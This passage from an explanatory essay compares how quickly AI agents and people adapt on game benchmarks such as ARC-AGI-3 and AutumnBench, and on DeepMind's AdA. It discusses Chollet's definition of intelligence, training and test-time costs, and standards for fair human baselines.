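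Models did worse on games that required more memory, planning or world-model learning. When Ying and colleagues grouped games by their main demand, models averaged 15.5 on the 17 games that mainly tested vision, 3.6 on four planning games and 4.2 on three world-model learning games. The last two groups are too small to rank against each other, and no game had memory as its main demand.

Individual games give the clearest evidence about learning. In one, the player pours coloured liquids between tubes, and a pour works only if the top colours match. Both people and GPT-5.2 tried forbidden pours at first, but people soon stopped, while GPT-5.2 often kept repeating them. On the ten public games, people's scores rose steadily over the two minutes, while the models' scores usually levelled off early or never rose.

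Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, scored 12.5 on the ten public games, compared with 5.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. Both the model and the harness changed, so it is unclear which mattered more. The Opus 4.5 score is also very uncertain because there were only ten games; its 95% interval is 2 to 17.

### Do the tests agree on what is hard?

The published gaps between people and models cover models only up to Claude Opus 4.6. That model could hardly play ARC-AGI-3, which newer models have since almost mastered. Results from the same generation on AutumnBench and AI GameStore are therefore a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. People had a large advantage on all three tests at the time, but it may not have disappeared on all three together, because the tests make different demands, as this table shows.

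| Demand on the model | ARC-AGI-3 | AutumnBench | AI GameStore | SIMA 2's new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering hidden rules | Main demand | Main demand | Small in most games | Part of many tasks |
| Discovering the goal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Acting while the world keeps moving | No | No | No | Yes |
| Learning from chance events | No | In 17 of 43 worlds | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
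| Noticing that a known rule has changed | No | In a third of the tasks | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

The tests' results agree most closely on hidden rules. In early 2026, models struggled to find these rules in ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench, and did badly on the few AI GameStore games that depended on them. They also failed in similar ways, by keeping a theory after the evidence contradicted it or repeating an action that had already failed. GPT-6 Astra and its rivals have since overcome this difficulty in ARC-AGI-3, whose games are turn-based and predictable.

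AutumnBench would be a good test of whether that ability extends further, because in some of its worlds an agent can learn by waiting, and one observation may not be enough to answer a question. Chance alone doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for earlier models, though, since the original five models did better in the worlds with chance events than in the predictable ones. People did about equally well in both.

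Long-term memory is harder to assess, because what a model can remember depends on the harness, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Ying and colleagues list memory among the models' main weaknesses, but their harness relied on notes and recent history. AI GameStore's two-minute games are also too short to test whether a model would remember something it learned an hour earlier.

Real-time control is the largest gap in the evidence. Dubey's platform game and EMPA's games kept moving while people played, but most current tests pause for the model. AI GameStore's models scored about as badly on games that needed little precise timing as they did overall, so slow reactions were not their only problem. SIMA 2 had to keep up with a moving world, so its designers used a small model with a short memory. The models with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores can think with no time limit before each move, and none of these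 studies tests whether they could adapt as well without the pauses.

Changing rules may be difficult for a different reason. The rules in AdA's tasks stay the same throughout an episode, so its prior gives it no reason to expect a change. AutumnBench players know in advance that a rule will change, which removes that obstacle, yet change detection was the worst of Opus 4.6's three results. Scores on the three tests aren't directly comparable, but this one requires a player to know the old rules well enough to notice the first departure from them. A harder version would change a rule without warning, so the player would also have to realise that their knowledge was out of date.

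## Counting prior experience, computation and time on both sides

All the players in these tests had learned something before the first trial: AdA from training in XLand, GPT-6 Astra from human writing, and people from a lifetime of experience. They also put very different amounts of thought into each move. Whether an agent adapts as fast as a person depends on which of these differences the comparison takes into account.

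### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the first ARC puzzles, criticizes tests of skill. If developers know a task in advance, they can get a high score by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. The score then reflects what the developers put in and shows little about how well the system learns.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form, one task contributes this amount:

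value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the system's possible courses of training, then over all the tasks in a chosen range. Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. The other three terms are shares of a solution. Suppose the shortest program that performs the task well enough is 1,000 characters long.

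- Priors are the share of the program that the system contains before it starts. If its initial state leaves 800 characters to write, its priors are 0.2.
- Experience is the share that the system's observations could supply during training. Only relevant and new information counts, so repeating a lesson adds nothing for a learner that understood it the first time.
- Difficulty is the share still missing when the initial system is combined with the simplest program that was perfect in training. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is 0, because the test required no adaptation.

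Suppose three learners reach the same skill on equally valuable tasks with a difficulty of 0.5. The first has priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.3, so its efficiency is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has the same priors but needs experience of 0.6, so its efficiency is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63. The third needs experience of only 0.3 but starts with priors of 0.5, so its efficiency is also 0.63. A test that recorded only how much practice each learner needed would rank the first and third equally.

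Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real comparison, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task and nobody can write out everything a person knows. Chollet calls it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully. He recommends instead comparing two systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach the same level. The original ARC puzzles therefore assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and geometry.

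The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. Even if intelligence includes much else, a claim about speed of adaptation is a claim about efficient learning, so his distinction between priors and experience applies to it.

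### Four centuries of practice

XLand runs at 30 frames per second, and AdA acts on every fourth frame, so it makes 7.5 decisions per second. If each of its 100 billion training steps is one decision, its training amounts to 13.3 billion seconds of play (100 billion / 7.5), or about 420 years.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* never explicitly defines a training step, and sometimes uses "frames" for the same counts. If each step were one frame of the game, which runs at 30 frames per second, the total would be about 106 years. But the paper estimates computation by counting each step as one pass through the network, which supports the larger figure. Counted that way, the 25 billion steps used to train AdA's teacher add another 106 years. DeepMind trained both on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

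AdA's training lasted about 40 million times as long as the longest eight-trial test in the human comparison, which takes 5 minutes and 20 seconds. A 30-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for 20 years. AdA played for about 21 times that long, all of it in XLand. The human players had experienced XLand only through 23 practice tasks and any probe tasks they had already attempted.

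AdA practised on less than 0.2% of its pool of 25 billion tasks, however. The curriculum ran each task it selected for 30 trials of at least 75 steps, so the 100 billion training steps allowed at most 100 billion / (30 × 75) = 44 million selections, some of which were repeats.

Training also takes far more computation than adapting to a new task. By Bauer and colleagues' estimates, a network of AdA's size performs about 17.6 billion arithmetic operations per decision, or about 42 trillion in the longest eight-trial test. Playing and learning from 100 billion steps takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly 50 million times as many. We can't compare these figures with people's because there is no agreed way to count the operations in a human brain.

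### Whether AdA's training should count

One view is that AdA's training corresponds to human evolution and upbringing. On this view, AdA's 420 years of training shouldn't be added to the few minutes it needs to learn a new task, just as nobody adds a player's childhood to the time they need to learn a new board game. This is a reasonable way to count for someone who wants to use the agent, because DeepMind trains it once and the training time per task falls with every new task. Spread over a million new tasks, 420 years of practice comes to less than four hours each.

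The analogy is weaker as a claim about learning ability. Evolution and childhood prepared people for objects, space and goals, and DeepMind chose probe tasks that people find intuitive, but people did not grow up in XLand. Chollet describes evolution as passing on information slowly and in small amounts, and only about stable features of the world. AdA trained with the same shapes, colours, physics and kinds of rules that it met in the test, so it was more like an experienced chess player facing a new position than a newcomer to chess.

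On most of the held-out tasks, AdA's score rose with more trials, so it must have discovered something during the test. If it had simply acquired ready-made answers in training, it would have done about as well on its first trial as on its last. This counts against the opposing view that the comparison has to include training because training had already covered what was tested.

Training could still have given the agents experience with the parts from which the tasks are built. That would help explain why the XLand-MiniGrid agents did badly on unfamiliar types of goal, and why AdA failed Spacer Tool even after a demonstration.

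Chollet's account helps to separate the two views because it divides prior knowledge into kinds. Knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects persist, must be equal on both sides or counted, but knowledge about how to learn need not be, because Chollet regards a good learning strategy as part of intelligence. AdA acquired both kinds in training: it learned to try combinations and remember the results, and it learned what objects in XLand tend to do. Nobody has measured how much of its speed comes from each.

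The claim about AdA's speed at test time therefore need not count the 420 years, as long as it is limited to tasks like those AdA practised on. A claim that AdA learns as efficiently as people has to count those years. An experiment could test whether the speed comes mainly from a general learning strategy by giving several agents equal amounts of training in worlds that share more or fewer parts with the test. If it does, agents trained in less similar worlds should adapt almost as fast as those trained in more similar ones.

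### What a game costs Astra and a person

AdA's practice can be counted, but only OpenAI knows how much of GPT-6 Astra's training resembled the ARC-AGI-3 games. Nobody has a sensible way to convert reading most of the public internet into years of play, either. It is easier to compare the resources Astra and people used during the test.

ARC Prize reported what each of Astra's runs on the 55 semi-private games cost. Its most successful run, with the Provider Adapter, cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The lowest fee for human testers works out at $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. These figures lead to several different prices for one game:

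| What the price covers | Cost per game |
|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness, maximum effort | $475 |
| Astra, Provider Adapter, high effort | $342 |
| Fee for one human attempt, without the bonus | $12.78 |
| Fees for one complete human solution, with the bonus | About $35 |
| Electricity equivalent of one attempt's brain energy | $0.0007 |

The fourth figure is derived from the public games, on which people completed 42% of their attempts; the foundation did not calculate it. At $12.78 per attempt, each complete solution cost about $30 in fees, or about $35 with the bonus. Astra cost about ten times as much as that $35, and 27 times as much as the fee for a single attempt. The hidden games are harder, so a human solution there probably cost more than $35.

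The electricity figure compares the cost of a brain's energy with Astra's price, which makes Astra look about half a million times as expensive. ARC Prize assumes that a brain uses 20 watts and counts only the cost of that energy, whereas Astra's price also has to cover computers, staff and profit. Comparing energy use would require knowing how much electricity Astra used, which ARC Prize does not report.

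The price of the same work can also change. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. At Sol's prices, the same tokens would have cost $137 per game instead of $342. The foundation's cost figures may not be final. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch.

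A similar comparison on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles favoured the model. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at a cost of $1.90 per task, while people received $5 per task plus $115 to $150 for attending. Leaving out the attendance fee greatly understates the cost of using people, but including it counts what they were paid for travel and waiting as well as for thinking.

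### Thinking that the move count leaves out

At list prices, $342 would buy at most 6.8 million tokens of output, or several million words. Astra wrote less than that because some of the money went on input, but the limit shows how much an agent can reason while making few moves. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, long enough to read perhaps 2,000 words.

Astra's runs cost less at maximum reasoning effort than with reasoning off. The cost fell from $23,457 to $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and from $49,791 to $26,098 with the Standard harness. This is probably because a model that reasons longer needs fewer moves, and it has to process the game again at each move. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total and took less than a third of the time.

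An agent can thus score higher by thinking more and making fewer moves. Rewarding this makes sense when moves are expensive or dangerous, as they might be for a robot. It makes less sense in a game where extra moves carry no penalty, as was the case for the human testers. Chollet's 2019 paper lists time, computation, energy and risk as separate kinds of efficiency that a tester might measure. Because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves, a model can outscore people while using far more of some other resources.

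ARC Prize notes that people also had no scratch pad and no way to run code, so it treats Astra's results in the PRO-LONG harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Astra scored 99.9% without a code tool, but even the Standard harness lets a model write down exact coordinates for use in the next turn, while a person has to remember them.

It is unclear how much this matters. People see the whole grid as a picture, so they may not need written coordinates, but a model that reads the grid as text may depend on them. The foundation could test this by giving some new testers pencil and paper, telling others that moves count, and doing both for a third group. Astra used 51.7% fewer moves than the human baseline, and that advantage would almost disappear if the new testers' move counts fell by half.

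### Which human score to use

Even when both sides play under the same conditions, the choice of human score can decide the result. In the best-known example, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind compared an agent called DQN with a professional games tester on Atari games. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played rounds of up to five minutes.

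Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that this was too low a bar for the word "superhuman" and proposed human world records instead. In Breakout, random play scores about 2 points, the tester scored about 32, DQN about 401, and the record is 864. With random play as the low reference, DQN's normalised score depends on the high one:

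- Against the tester: (401 − 2) / (32 − 2) = 13.3
- Against the record: (401 − 2) / (864 − 2) = 0.46

In the same game, an agent can therefore be rated 13 times as good as a person or less than half as good, depending on the human score used for comparison. Toromanoff's team also tested Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, under standardised conditions. Rainbow was well above human level by the usual measure, but its score in the median game was only a few per cent of the way from random play to the record.

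The tester's score is a valid measure of a skilled player after a little practice, and the record is a valid measure of what someone can achieve after years of playing one game. But neither measures whether people learn faster than DQN, because the amounts of practice differed. DQN had practised each game for about 38 days of playing time, hundreds of times as long as the tester, and record holders may have practised for longer than DQN. Comparing learning speed requires scores from people and agents after the same amount of practice, as in the Atari learning curves that Tsividis and colleagues recorded.

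ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem in one respect, because it counts only a person's first attempt. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), more than 1,200 people had already played the preview games online, but some might have practised anonymously before logging in. The foundation could not be sure that their recorded first attempts were really their first, so it paid for supervised sessions.

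The foundation still had to decide which first-time player to use as the baseline, and it switched to the median player on 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Models scored under 1% at the time, so the foundation was not reacting to models nearing human scores. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 objects that a baseline taken only from successful players sets the human score at 100% by definition, without examining how the average person does. The objection is weaker against Astra's result than against the launch slogan, because including people who gave up would generally lower the human standard, and Astra would still beat it.

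### Standards for a human baseline

Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed general rules for comparing people with machines. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrows a distinction from the study of the mind between competence, which is what a person or machine knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what they show in a particular test. For example, a player who fully understands a puzzle may still fail it because of a slow connection.

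Firestone's main examples concern image recognition. Machines sometimes misclassify a picture after changes too faint for people to see. Comparing people and machines on such pictures partly tests eyesight, so the errors are weaker evidence than they seem that the two see the world very differently. Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, or designing a different task for each that tests the same ability. In one study he discusses, people who had to choose from the labels available to the machine could often guess which wrong label it had picked.

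These suggestions would be easy to apply to AdA. DeepMind could have added artificial lag to AdA's controls, or shown people the same low-resolution picture that AdA saw. Either change would have let DeepMind measure the effect of unequal conditions instead of guessing at it.

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) propose that researchers take account of known differences between people and algorithms, give both the same trials, and follow good practice in psychology, including ethical review and asking participants about their experience. Asking participants can reveal problems that researchers would otherwise not know to allow for, such as the lag that AdA's human players reported.

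Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined 115 human baselines used to evaluate general-purpose models and found many poorly designed or documented (*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*). Their checklist includes which population the participants represent, whether there are enough of them, how uncertain the results are, and whether others can inspect the data.

The table applies a selection of these standards to the two studies:

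| Standard | Proposed by | AdA | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar prior knowledge and practice | Chollet | No: about 420 years in XLand against 23 practice tasks | Unknown for models; no practice for people |
| Equal limits on seeing, acting and remembering | Firestone | Partly: only people had lag, and only AdA had a blurred view | Partly: same controls, but only models had written notes |
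| The same trials for both | Cowley and colleagues | Yes, but people remembered earlier tasks | Yes, but models had a limit on moves |
| A well-described group of people | Wei and colleagues | Partly: 100 paid players, with few details | Mostly: about ten members of the public per game |
| A human score that includes failures | momom2 | Yes | No |
| A measure of uncertainty | Wei and colleagues | No test of equal speed | None reported with Astra's 96% |
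| Human data open to others | Wei and colleagues | Scores for each task | Full replays, for public games only |

The main problem with the AdA study is the difference between the agents' and people's prior practice, which no adjustment to the scores can remove. ARC-AGI-3 documents its human participants more carefully, although ARC Prize counts 458 in its published dataset and 486 in the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The main problem with ARC-AGI-3 is that outsiders can't know what the models practised on.

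Some of the other gaps would be easy to close. ARC Prize could publish Astra's thinking time and token count for each level beside its moves, and show how much the 96% varies when a different set of ten people provides the baseline. Many late levels have only a handful of successful players, so the variation could be large for a single level, even if Astra's lead over the median player is too wide for this to change the overall result.
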